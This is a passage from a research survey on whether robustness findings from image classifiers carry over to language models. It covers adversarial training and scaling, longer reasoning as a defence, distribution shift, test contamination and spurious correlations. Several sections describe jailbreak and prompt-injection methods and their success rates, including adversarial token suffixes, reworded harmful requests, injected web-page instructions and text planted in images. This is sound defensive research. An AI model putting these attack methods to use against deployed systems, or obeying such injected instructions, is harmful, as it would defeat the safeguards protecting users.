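Attacks on language models therefore transfer only under some conditions. Text attacks often transfer, most reliably between models with similar representations. Picture attacks on vision-language models transferred poorly until researchers found ways to keep them from overfitting. Whether an attack transfers depends on where it enters the model, not on whether the data is an image, as the ResNet18 experiment shows most clearly. For vision-language models, this is a strong tendency rather than a rule. Of the four explanations, the form of the input fits this evidence worst, because it predicted that attacks would transfer less often on text, yet text attacks transferred better than picture attacks between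 vision-language models. The training regime fits better, since Schaeffer and colleagues' picture attacks transferred only between models with nearly the same training history.

Given Cui and colleagues' results, a developer would be unwise to rely on mismatched connectors to defend against transfer attacks, although *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* suggests that they are a natural defence.

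## Do larger models resist attacks better?

Larger image classifiers trained on more images are harder to fool, but only if they also undergo adversarial training. Language models follow a similar pattern with size. Researchers can also ask whether a language model resists attacks better when it reasons for longer before answering, a question with no close counterpart in image classification.

### More pictures and bigger networks

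In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled pictures to the 50,000 labelled ones in CIFAR-10 and used guessed labels for the new pictures, as in Raghunathan and colleagues' staircase problem. After adversarial training on all the pictures, their network classified 62.5% of attacked images correctly, compared with 55.4% for a similar method without the extra pictures. A network trained on the same pictures without adversarial training classified 96.4% of ordinary images correctly but none of the attacked ones.

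Guessed labels are good enough because robustness mostly means giving the same answer to a picture and to slightly altered copies of it. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found that unlabelled pictures gave more than 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled ones gave. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a gain of 1.83 points from increasing the number of extra images from 200,000 to 500,000, but suggests that extra images help only if they resemble those in CIFAR-10.

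Making a model larger improves its resistance to attacks more when it also has more training data. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, adversarially trained vision transformers of several sizes. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, the medium-sized model classified 54.7% of attacked images correctly, and a large one that needed much more computation classified 54.9%. With 13 million pictures and longer training, the scores rose to 58.3% and 60.5%. Their biggest network, with a billion weights and over a billion training pictures, reached 71.0% on a stricter test, where the previous record was 59.6%. It also scored 13 to 14 points higher than earlier networks on two kinds of pixel change that its training had not covered.

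Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far this can go on CIFAR-10. For a network with N weights and D training images of ideal quality, they modelled the loss as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where the other letters are constants fitted to their training runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays. Their best network reached 74% under attack, and the formula predicts a plateau near 90%. People also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly one in ten no longer looked like what its label said. So an attack within the usual pixel budget can sometimes change the right answer, which Raghunathan and colleagues had assumed it could not. Reaching even the human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the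 best processors of the time.

### Language models from 7.6 million to 14 billion weights

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues ran the main retest in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024, revised 2025). They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tests were classification tasks with two possible answers, such as whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, or which of two words is longer. This let them clearly define a successful attack as one that changed the model's answer from correct to wrong. They also tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests, with another language model as the judge.

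All three of their attacks add a short string of tokens to the text. One picks the tokens at random, one is the gradient-guided attack Jain and colleagues had used, and one builds the string token by token without gradients.

Without adversarial training, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not others. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted attacks better when judging which of two conversations was less harmful, but not when spotting spam.

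Chance explains some of this. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), the team's first report on the project, compared copies of the same model that differed only in random settings or in the exact point at which pretraining stopped. These differences could affect a model's resistance to attacks more than doubling its size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase.

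The chat models were the exception, since each larger one refused harmful requests more reliably under attack. Howe and colleagues think this is because the models had already been given safety training. That would fit the results from vision, but the researchers had no versions of these models without safety training for comparison.

They then trained the classifiers adversarially, adding 200 newly attacked examples in each round. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and accuracy on ordinary text stayed the same or rose. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round takes more computing on a larger model, so smaller models reached that level with less computing overall. Success rates fell at similar speeds at all sizes, so large models kept any initial lead but did not extend it.

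Larger models had a clearer advantage when the attack differed from the one used in training, where the string always came at the end of the text. When the attacker put it nine-tenths of the way through, larger models kept most of their resistance, while smaller ones improved slowly or not at all. When it came at the start, training did not reliably protect models of any size. The first version of the study found that training on random strings protected only the larger models against the gradient attack, but the revision found that it helped small models more.

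### Who gains when both sides spend more?

An attack of 100 steps costs more on a large model than on a small one, because every step runs the model. To compare sizes fairly, Howe and colleagues express both sides' computing as a fraction of what pretraining cost. Training a model with N weights on T tokens takes about 6NT operations. Every Pythia model read 300 billion tokens, so pretraining cost

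6 × N × (3 × 10¹¹) = 1.8 × 10¹² × N

which is about 2.1 × 10²² operations for the largest.

On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of the compute used for pretraining succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. For the largest model, these fractions come to about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations for the attack and 2 × 10¹⁷ for the defence. The defender gains a lot for the compute used, but the attacker can respond by using more compute.

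The researchers therefore asked how much an attacker must spend to succeed 2% of the time, and how this amount grows with spending on defence. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relation is roughly a straight line, which means that

attacker's cost ≈ c × (defender's cost)^s

where s is the slope of the line. If s were 1, each doubling by the defender would force the attacker to double too. For every model they studied, s was below 1. Suppose it is 0.8, a number invented for illustration. When the defender doubles spending, the attacker needs only 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as much. After ten doublings, the defender is spending 1,024 times the original amount and the attacker 256 times. If both sides double their spending on a model of fixed size, the attacker gains.

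Moving to a larger model shifts the whole line in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues conclude that defence could win in the long run if this continues. There are three reasons to doubt this. Some of the shift may simply reflect the extra compute that each query to a larger model takes. The slope was worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. And the calculation counts the attacker's compute separately for each text, although a jailbreak that works on many requests, or transfers from a model that takes less compute to run, needs less compute per request. Adam Gleave, a co-author, is now relatively optimistic about defence, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, but he credits reasoning and monitoring more than size.

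### Does longer reasoning help?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its developer can make it write more of them. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reported the first positive results from longer reasoning, using the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage where the attacker tried to make it answer 42. In another, it faced prompt injections on a web page. Most of these attacks stopped working as the models reasoned for longer. The researchers had done no adversarial training on these tasks, and longer reasoning also improves ordinary performance, so this defence avoids the usual loss of accuracy.

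Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how long it was reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest. The three settings in between all averaged about 16, and each average is based on only 20 successful prompts, so the trend is rough.

Longer reasoning did little to prevent attacks when an automated attacker could freely reword harmful requests. The attacker usually removed signs of bad intent until answering no longer clearly broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to vague rules, and argue that reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule but cannot supply a missing one.

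Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same division in 12 open models. They cut the reasoning off at a set length or added the word "Wait" to prolong it. Raising the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored from about 35% to 75%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed in any model.

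They also objected that such tests look only at the final answer. If an attacker can read the reasoning, every token is another chance to reveal something. If each token carries a risk of at least p, the chance of at least one leak in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If p were 0.0001, a made-up value, the probability would be 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning instead of the answer, one model's robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew. The same models can therefore look safer or less safe with longer reasoning, depending on whether the answer or the reasoning is scored. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a stray sentence in the reasoning may be harmless, though a leaked password would do harm.

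The objection most relevant to vision comes from *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), which notes that reasoning had helped much less against altered images. On one set, o1's vision version was wrong 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time at the longest reasoning setting. The paper proposes that extra reasoning helps only if training has already prepared the model for inputs like the attacked one, so a model that misperceives a picture can't reason its way to the right answer.

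To test this, they took a reasoning model that gained little from thinking longer about attacked images and adversarially trained only its vision encoder. Longer reasoning then helped a lot. In a separate experiment, they told three related models to ignore text planted in a picture, while an attacker altered the pixels to make them repeat it. The instruction made the most robust model much harder to attack, did almost nothing for a moderately robust one, and did not protect the one without adversarial training.

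### The evidence from 2026

Newer work on harmful requests is less favourable to reasoning. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 complied least often when their reasoning was switched off. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that attacks reduced safety 20% to 45% more in models that reason, and suggests that each reasoning step is another opportunity to manipulate the model. By contrast, *RAPO* (2026) found that models devoted a larger share of their reasoning to safety when they resisted an attack than when they complied. Such reasoning may protect them, or models that are already likely to refuse may just write more about safety.

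In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) give reason to suspect the second. For four open reasoning models, they trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would eventually refuse, based on its representation at the first token of the reasoning. The classifier was right up to 88% of the time, with refusals and compliance weighted equally. The first word itself predicted almost nothing. When they fixed the first fifth of the reasoning and let the model continue several times, the continuations nearly always ended in the same decision.

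An early decision can still be a good one, so Ri and colleagues also compared each model with its reasoning on and off. Between 70% and 97% of the decisions stayed the same. With reasoning on, three of the models became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth refused more of both, so none improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. This weakens the case for reasoning as a defence against harmful requests, but they did not test prompt injection, where the earlier gains were largest.

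### Is it the same finding in both fields?

Findings from vision and language agree fairly well that, with adversarial training, larger models learn robustness from fewer examples and cope better with somewhat unfamiliar attacks. This suggests that the training regime explains when size helps. Experiments on reasoning about images support this, because whether extra reasoning helped also depended on adversarial training.

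These results match only part of the original claim. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, so Howe and colleagues tested the effect of size but not of more unlabelled data. They also chose a different attack strength for each task so that success rates would not all be near 0% or 100%. A stronger attack might have removed the advantage that larger models without adversarial training had on film reviews, just as strong attacks reduce the accuracy of undefended image classifiers to zero.

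The comparison with vision models is sound for text classifiers attacked with a short added string, because limiting the string's length is reasonably similar to limiting pixel changes. It is much weaker for chatbots, whose attackers can write anything. Larger models may even be easier for these attackers to exploit. Howe and colleagues cite work in which filling a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour succeeded more often against larger models, presumably because they learn better from examples. A vague definition of success is a smaller difference than it seems, because image attacks have a similar problem. An attacker can reword a request until it is acceptable or alter a picture until it no longer fits its label, and in either case the model's response may not be a mistake.

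A decisive experiment would train transformers on images and on text, varying model size and the amount of pretraining data independently. Each model would be trained with and without adversarial training, which would use a fixed fraction of the pretraining compute. The text models would face both the short strings used in training and an attacker who can write anything and has a goal that a program can check, such as extracting a password. If adversarially trained models resisted both attacks better as they grew, the vision finding would apply to chatbots too. If size helped only against the short strings, the findings would agree only on the narrow problem that both fields have studied. Repeating the text tests at several reasoning lengths would also show whether adversarial training makes reasoning more useful on text, as it does on images.

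## Does performance on familiar data predict performance on new data?

Models also fail without being attacked, because the data they are used on differ from their training data. An image classifier's accuracy on the usual test set predicts its accuracy on a new one, often to within a percentage point or two. For language models, this holds within groups of similar models, but not always across groups.

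### The ImageNet remake

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and roughly the same years as the originals, and had workers on the same platform check the labels using the same instructions. Every classifier was less accurate on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

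An obvious suspicion was that the field had overfitted to the old test. Researchers had compared models on the same images for almost ten years and might have kept the designs that happened to suit them. In that case the later models, which had gone through the most tuning, should have gained little on new images. In fact the results fitted

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

so a point gained on the old test was worth slightly more than a point on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level.

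In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later traced most of the drop to how Recht's team had matched the new images to the old ones. Once they corrected for a bias in the human judgements used for the matching, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The size of such a drop therefore depends as much on how the test was built as on the models, which makes it less informative than the close relation between old and new accuracy.

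### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, checked how widely this relation holds, using more than 3,000 trained models and many kinds of distribution shift. They plotted each model's accuracy on the familiar test against its accuracy on the new one. The points lay close to a line of the form

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

where a and b are the same for all the models. The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a gain of one point is harder to get. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2.

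The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation (R²) among 219 ImageNet models on the remade test, and 99.7% among 1,060 CIFAR-10 models on a remake of that dataset. On CIFAR-10, even old methods such as nearest neighbours were on the same line as modern networks. Training for longer or on more images of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it.

Some shifts broke the pattern. Among networks trained to spot tumours in tissue slides, those with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. On wildlife camera photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from random weights.

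### Height above the line

If better models do better everywhere, a high score on new data doesn't show that a model is especially robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined *effective robustness* as

ρ = new accuracy − β(familiar accuracy)

where β is the new accuracy that the line predicts. A model on the line has ρ = 0, and a model above it loses less than its familiar accuracy would suggest.

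In the paper's example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. To calculate ρ we also need a line, for which we use the invented values a = 1 and b = −0.4.

| | Familiar accuracy | New accuracy | Predicted by the line | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 67.1% | +7.9 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 81.1% | −5.1 points |

For model A, Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84. Subtracting 0.4 gives 0.44, which converts back to 67.1%. Model B is slightly more accurate on the new data, so it is the better choice of the two. But whatever model A's developers did is worth copying, because it added almost eight points beyond what ordinary progress would have brought.

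Taori and colleagues found few real cases like model A among 204 ImageNet models. Most techniques meant to improve robustness left models on the line for natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied image collections, but one network trained this way gained only 2.1 points, and another, trained on 300 million images, ended up slightly below the line.

Training can also produce a positive ρ while making a network less accurate on the new data. On sets of nearly identical video frames, adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points above the line. But among networks of one standard design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the hardest frames by 8.5 points on average. It had reduced ordinary accuracy so much that the line predicted even lower accuracy on those frames.

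### Does the line hold for question answering?

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) repeated the ImageNet experiment on SQuAD, in which a model answers a question by picking out words from a passage. They used the same crowdsourcing process to write new questions about passages from four sources, and tested more than 100 models submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard. They scored the models by F1, which measures how well the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

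On new passages from Wikipedia, the original source, scores changed by about 1.5 points, so there was again no sign of overfitting to the public test. Scores dropped more on passages from the other three sources.

| Source of passages | Average drop, models | Drop, humans | Slope of the line | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
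| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The linear relationship between models' scores on familiar and new data held, although the fit was looser for bigger shifts. The researchers provided the human answers themselves, after practising on 500 questions. Their scores barely fell on the new questions, so those questions can't have been much harder in themselves, and people scored well above the line that the models followed. With the ImageNet remake, it was less clear whether the images or the models caused the drop in scores.

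Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, extended the test to more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion weights, and to 15 datasets besides SQuAD, including ones on trivia, film plots and medical articles. Models fine-tuned on SQuAD in the standard way all followed one line, whatever their architecture. Two methods based on adversarial training and designed to improve robustness made no noticeable difference.

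Models that answered without fine-tuning were on a separate, higher line. Some of these saw a few solved examples in the prompt, and others saw only the passage and the question. The best fine-tuned model beat the best model given examples by more than ten points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of examples used to fine-tune GPT models from 16 to 1,024, effective robustness fell. How developers adapt a language model to a task therefore affects which line it follows.

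### Pretraining and size

Hendrycks and colleagues compared BERT-like models with older designs in 2020, measuring the gap between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data rather than height above a trend line. When judging how similar two sentences are, an older network lost over 35% of its performance on a new kind of text, while RoBERTa's performance rose slightly. A BERT model trained on sentence pairs from telephone conversations scored 81.4% on such pairs, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

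A gap can shrink just because a model is more accurate, since accuracy on new data often rises faster than accuracy on familiar data. This can't explain all of these results, because on film reviews the models differed little on the familiar data but a lot on the new data, where the pretrained ones did best. The pretrained models also differ from the older ones in architecture, so the better evidence that pretraining data matters is that RoBERTa was more robust than the large version of BERT, which was pretrained on less text.

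Larger language models weren't reliably more robust than smaller ones. Larger versions of BERT and a related model, ALBERT, had just as large a gap between performance on familiar and new data as smaller versions did, whereas larger image classifiers had shown smaller gaps. Awadalla and colleagues also found no strong link between size and effective robustness in BERT and GPT-2. Part of this apparent difference between vision and language may come from how robustness was measured. When Taori and colleagues controlled for ordinary accuracy, changing an image classifier's architecture brought little extra robustness either.

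### Estimating accuracy without labels

To find out where a model falls on the line, someone has to label the new data, which is often the expensive part. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way round this for image networks. They measured how often two models give the same answer, which requires no labels. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement follows one too, with the same slope and intercept:

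Φ⁻¹(agreement of f and g on new data) = a · Φ⁻¹(their agreement on familiar data) + b

A researcher can therefore find a and b from agreement alone, then apply them to a model's known accuracy. Suppose pairs of models that agree on 90% of familiar examples agree on 81% of new ones, and pairs that agree on 80% of familiar examples agree on 67% of new ones. This gives a ≈ 1 and b ≈ −0.4, the same as the invented line above. A model with 85% accuracy on familiar data should then get about 74% on the new data. Where accuracy doesn't follow a line, agreement usually doesn't either, so a researcher can also use agreement to spot when the method is likely to fail.

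The models have to make different enough mistakes. Image networks trained from random weights do, but lightly fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model may all make the same mistakes. They would then agree too often on new data, and the estimate would be too optimistic.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making the copies differ. The copies varied in the random starting weights of their final layer, the order of their training examples, or which tenth of the training examples they used. The image models were classifiers built on CLIP, and the text models were fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 and OPT, a family of models from Meta. The table gives the average error of the estimates as a percentage of the true score.

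| What differed between copies | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the final layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the training data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Choice of training data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Only the random final layer reliably made the two lines match, for both images and text. This is one of the closest parallels between the two fields, since the same procedure worked for apparently the same reason. The advantage was largest for the CLIP classifiers, where fine-tuning changed only the final layer. In the text models, fine-tuning changed every weight, so the copies could diverge in other ways too.

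Estimates improved when the collection also included models with different pretraining. The error was then 3.5% on Reddit, 4.9% on Amazon and 2.1% on SNLI, while the best estimates based on the models' own confidence were off by 9.2%, 7.3% and 3.8%. On the ImageNet remake, though, a confidence-based method had a lower error, 3.0% against 8.4%. These averages leave out shifts where agreement did not follow a line closely enough. The method also failed on pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned, which rules out the simplest way of applying it to a chatbot.

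### One line or several?

The 2024 study also found that, after fine-tuning, language models with different pretraining fell on the same line relating performance on familiar data to performance on new data. The models included GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and two chatbots built on Llama. Vision models pretrained on different images, by contrast, can perform differently on new data even when they are equally accurate on familiar data. The suggested reason is that collections of pretraining text resemble one another more than collections of images do.

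Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from more than 6,000 checkpoints, or saved stages of training. They measured loss instead of accuracy, which for a test question means how improbable the model finds the correct answer. Losses on two datasets x and y followed a curve,

loss on y ≈ K · (loss on x − Eₓ)^κ + E_y

where Eₓ and E_y are the lowest losses the model could reach with its pretraining data, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve a long way. Changing the size of the model or the training settings hardly moved it, and replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, made only a small difference.

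Two Llama models of the same size and architecture show how much training data can matter. One was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the other on C4, a more general collection. Both had an average loss of 3.58 on five sets of ordinary text, but on test questions the FineWeb-Edu model had an average loss of 4.04 and the C4 model 4.78.

The two studies may not conflict. The models that shared a line had all been fine-tuned on the same task, which may have removed differences left by pretraining. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning. Accuracy is also a coarser measure than loss. Someone could settle the matter by fine-tuning the FineWeb-Edu and C4 models on SQuAD and checking whether their lines merge.

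The vision finding therefore holds for language models only under certain conditions. Performance on familiar data predicts performance on new data among language models that developers adapted in the same way and, without fine-tuning, among models trained on the same text. This roughly matches the training-regime explanation's prediction. Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed how text is split into tokens and saw only minor effects, so the form of the input matters less than one might expect.

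### Which data are familiar to a chatbot?

All of this assumes that we know which test is the familiar one. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using the ImageNet remake as the new data. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the familiar test, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when that test was drawn from YFCC. Each group looked better when the "familiar" test was unfamiliar to it, because its low score on that test lowered the score that the line predicted for it on the new data.

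To correct for this, they predict accuracy on the new data from accuracy on both familiar tests, fitting a plane instead of a line. In a similar comparison on a CIFAR-10 remake, the ImageNet models were 3.9 points above the line based on CIFAR-10 accuracy alone, but only 0.6 points above the plane.

The same effect could explain some of the robustness that Awadalla and colleagues saw in models without fine-tuning, because SQuAD was a less familiar test for those models than for models trained on thousands of SQuAD questions. The problem is worse for commercial chatbots because their developers usually keep the training data secret. Outsiders can't tell which tests resemble that data, so they can't apply Shi and colleagues' remedy with any confidence.

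How far a model exceeds the score predicted from familiar data may also depend on which new data researchers choose. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and the newer OLMo 2 models, with up to 32 billion weights, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. During training, they repeatedly tested each model on one familiar dataset and seven new ones. For each new dataset, they calculated how far the model scored above or below the prediction based on its familiar-data score, then checked whether a model that beat the prediction on one new dataset also beat it on the others.

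Scores on different new datasets had no consistent relationship. They could rise and fall together in one model and move in opposite directions in another, and larger models were no more consistent. The largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, scored 86.0% on one new dataset and 49.7%, about chance, on another. Random variation between checkpoints may account for some of this, because each model learned from at most 128 examples. Still, the results are a good reason not to call a model robust just because it did well on one new test.

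A strong linear relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found groups of related examples within standard tests where the relation broke down, even though it held for the test as a whole. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the relation appears so often because popular tests leave out the shifts that would reduce the accuracy of models that rely on spurious correlations. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse on new data.

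### When the test may be in the training data

The web text used to train language models can also contain the test questions, and possibly the answers. Recht and colleagues looked for a different problem, the overfitting that occurs when researchers repeatedly choose whichever model scores best on a public test.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) modelled their experiment on the ImageNet remake. They had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8k, a public test of school arithmetic, and kept the new set, GSM1k, private. They also checked the difficulty more directly than the ImageNet team had. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.

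Some models did up to 8% worse on the new arithmetic problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families dropped, while the leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. On ImageNet, by contrast, all the classifiers had dropped by similar amounts and kept their order, as one would expect from a harder test. Language models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old arithmetic test tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The correlation was moderate, so memorisation is probably not the whole explanation.

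Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' results. The models' developers may have removed test questions from the training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough at arithmetic that having seen the questions made little difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even models with large drops could do real arithmetic. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

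GSM1k is useful evidence about closed models because it doesn't require knowing what they were trained on. But its problems closely imitate those in GSM8k, so a model that does equally well on both may still do badly on arithmetic that looks different, even though it didn't depend on memorised answers.

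## Do models learn and unlearn spurious correlations in the same way?

Image and text classifiers both learn spurious correlations, such as the water behind most waterbirds. The same two remedies help both, though they help less on text. Image and text models differ most when researchers fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model. Copies of an image model end up much alike, while copies of a text model can learn different shortcuts.

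### Four benchmarks and a measure

Most of the research uses two image datasets and two text datasets. In each, a cue predicts the right label for most examples but the wrong one for a rare group.

| Dataset | Task | Cue | Rare group in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (images) | Waterbird or landbird? | Water or land in the background | Waterbirds on land: 56 of 4,795 |
| CelebA (images) | Blond hair or not? | The person's gender | Blond men: 1,387 of 162,770 |
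| MultiNLI (text) | Does sentence B follow from sentence A, contradict it, or neither? | A negation such as "never" in sentence B | B follows although it has a negation: 1,521 of 206,175 |
| CivilComments (text) | Toxic comment or not? | A mention of gender, race, religion or LGBT people | Toxic comments that mention none of these |

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places. The cue in MultiNLI (MNLI) arose by accident, because the crowd workers who wrote the sentences often used a negation when they needed a contradiction.

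Researchers split the data by label and cue, measure accuracy in each group and report the lowest, called the worst-group accuracy. The group sizes below come from the Waterbirds training set, but the accuracies are invented.

| Group | Images | Accuracy (invented) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99% | 3,463 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 75% | 138 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 50% | 28 |
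| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 95% | 1,004 |

The model gets 4,633 of 4,795 images right, an average accuracy of 96.6%, but its worst-group accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. If it got all 56 waterbirds on land wrong, its average would still be 96.0%.

The basic finding that networks exploit spurious correlations carried over from images to text. After ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds but 60.0% on the worst group. The corresponding figures were 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% for BERT on MultiNLI. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports 92.1% and 55.6% for BERT on CivilComments.

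### Do larger models do worse on rare groups?

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that they do, at least when training gives rare groups extra weight. Their objective was to minimise the average of

L(θ, x, y) / p_g

where p_g is the share of the training data that belongs to the example's group g. On Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as one landbird on land.

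Their Waterbirds models were simple classifiers trained on the output of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18. The researchers varied model size by giving the classifier between one and 10,000 random combinations of that output. With 90 combinations, the worst-group error was 26.6%. Models large enough to fit every training example had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%. On CelebA, the worst-group error of a small convolutional network rose from 25.6% to over 60% as they made it wider. Average error fell on both datasets as the models grew.

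The proposed explanation is memorisation. A small model can't fit every example, and mistakes on the heavily weighted rare groups add a lot to the loss, so it has to learn what the bird looks like. A large model can use the background for most images and memorise the 56 exceptions. Its training loss is then zero in every group, so multiplying a group's loss by 62 has no effect. But memorising those exceptions doesn't help it classify new photographs of waterbirds on land.

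An artificial dataset of 3,000 examples supports this. Larger models had lower worst-group accuracy when 90% of the examples followed the cue and the cue was much less noisy than the feature that defined the label. When the researchers replaced the cue with noise, or made the groups equal in size, the largest models had the best worst-group accuracy. On the image datasets, discarding most of the common examples worked much better for large models than giving the rare ones more weight. A large model trained on under 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it.

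Pham and colleagues found that increasing model size did no harm on images or text. They used ordinary training, without giving rare groups extra weight. On Waterbirds, replacing a pretrained ResNet-18 with the much deeper ResNet-152 cut the worst-group error by about 18%. On CelebA, size made no clear difference.

The two results are compatible because the training objectives differ. Sagawa and colleagues also found that under ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every model size. Ordinary training gives rare groups so little weight that even small models do badly on them, so larger models have little room to do worse. Pham and colleagues recommend other methods when group labels are available, and their networks averaged only 39.5% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds.

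### Pretraining and class balance

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, trace much of the remaining disagreement to whether the model is pretrained and whether the classes are balanced, meaning that training gives equal weight to, say, landbirds and waterbirds. Balancing the classes requires only class labels, so nobody has to label the backgrounds.

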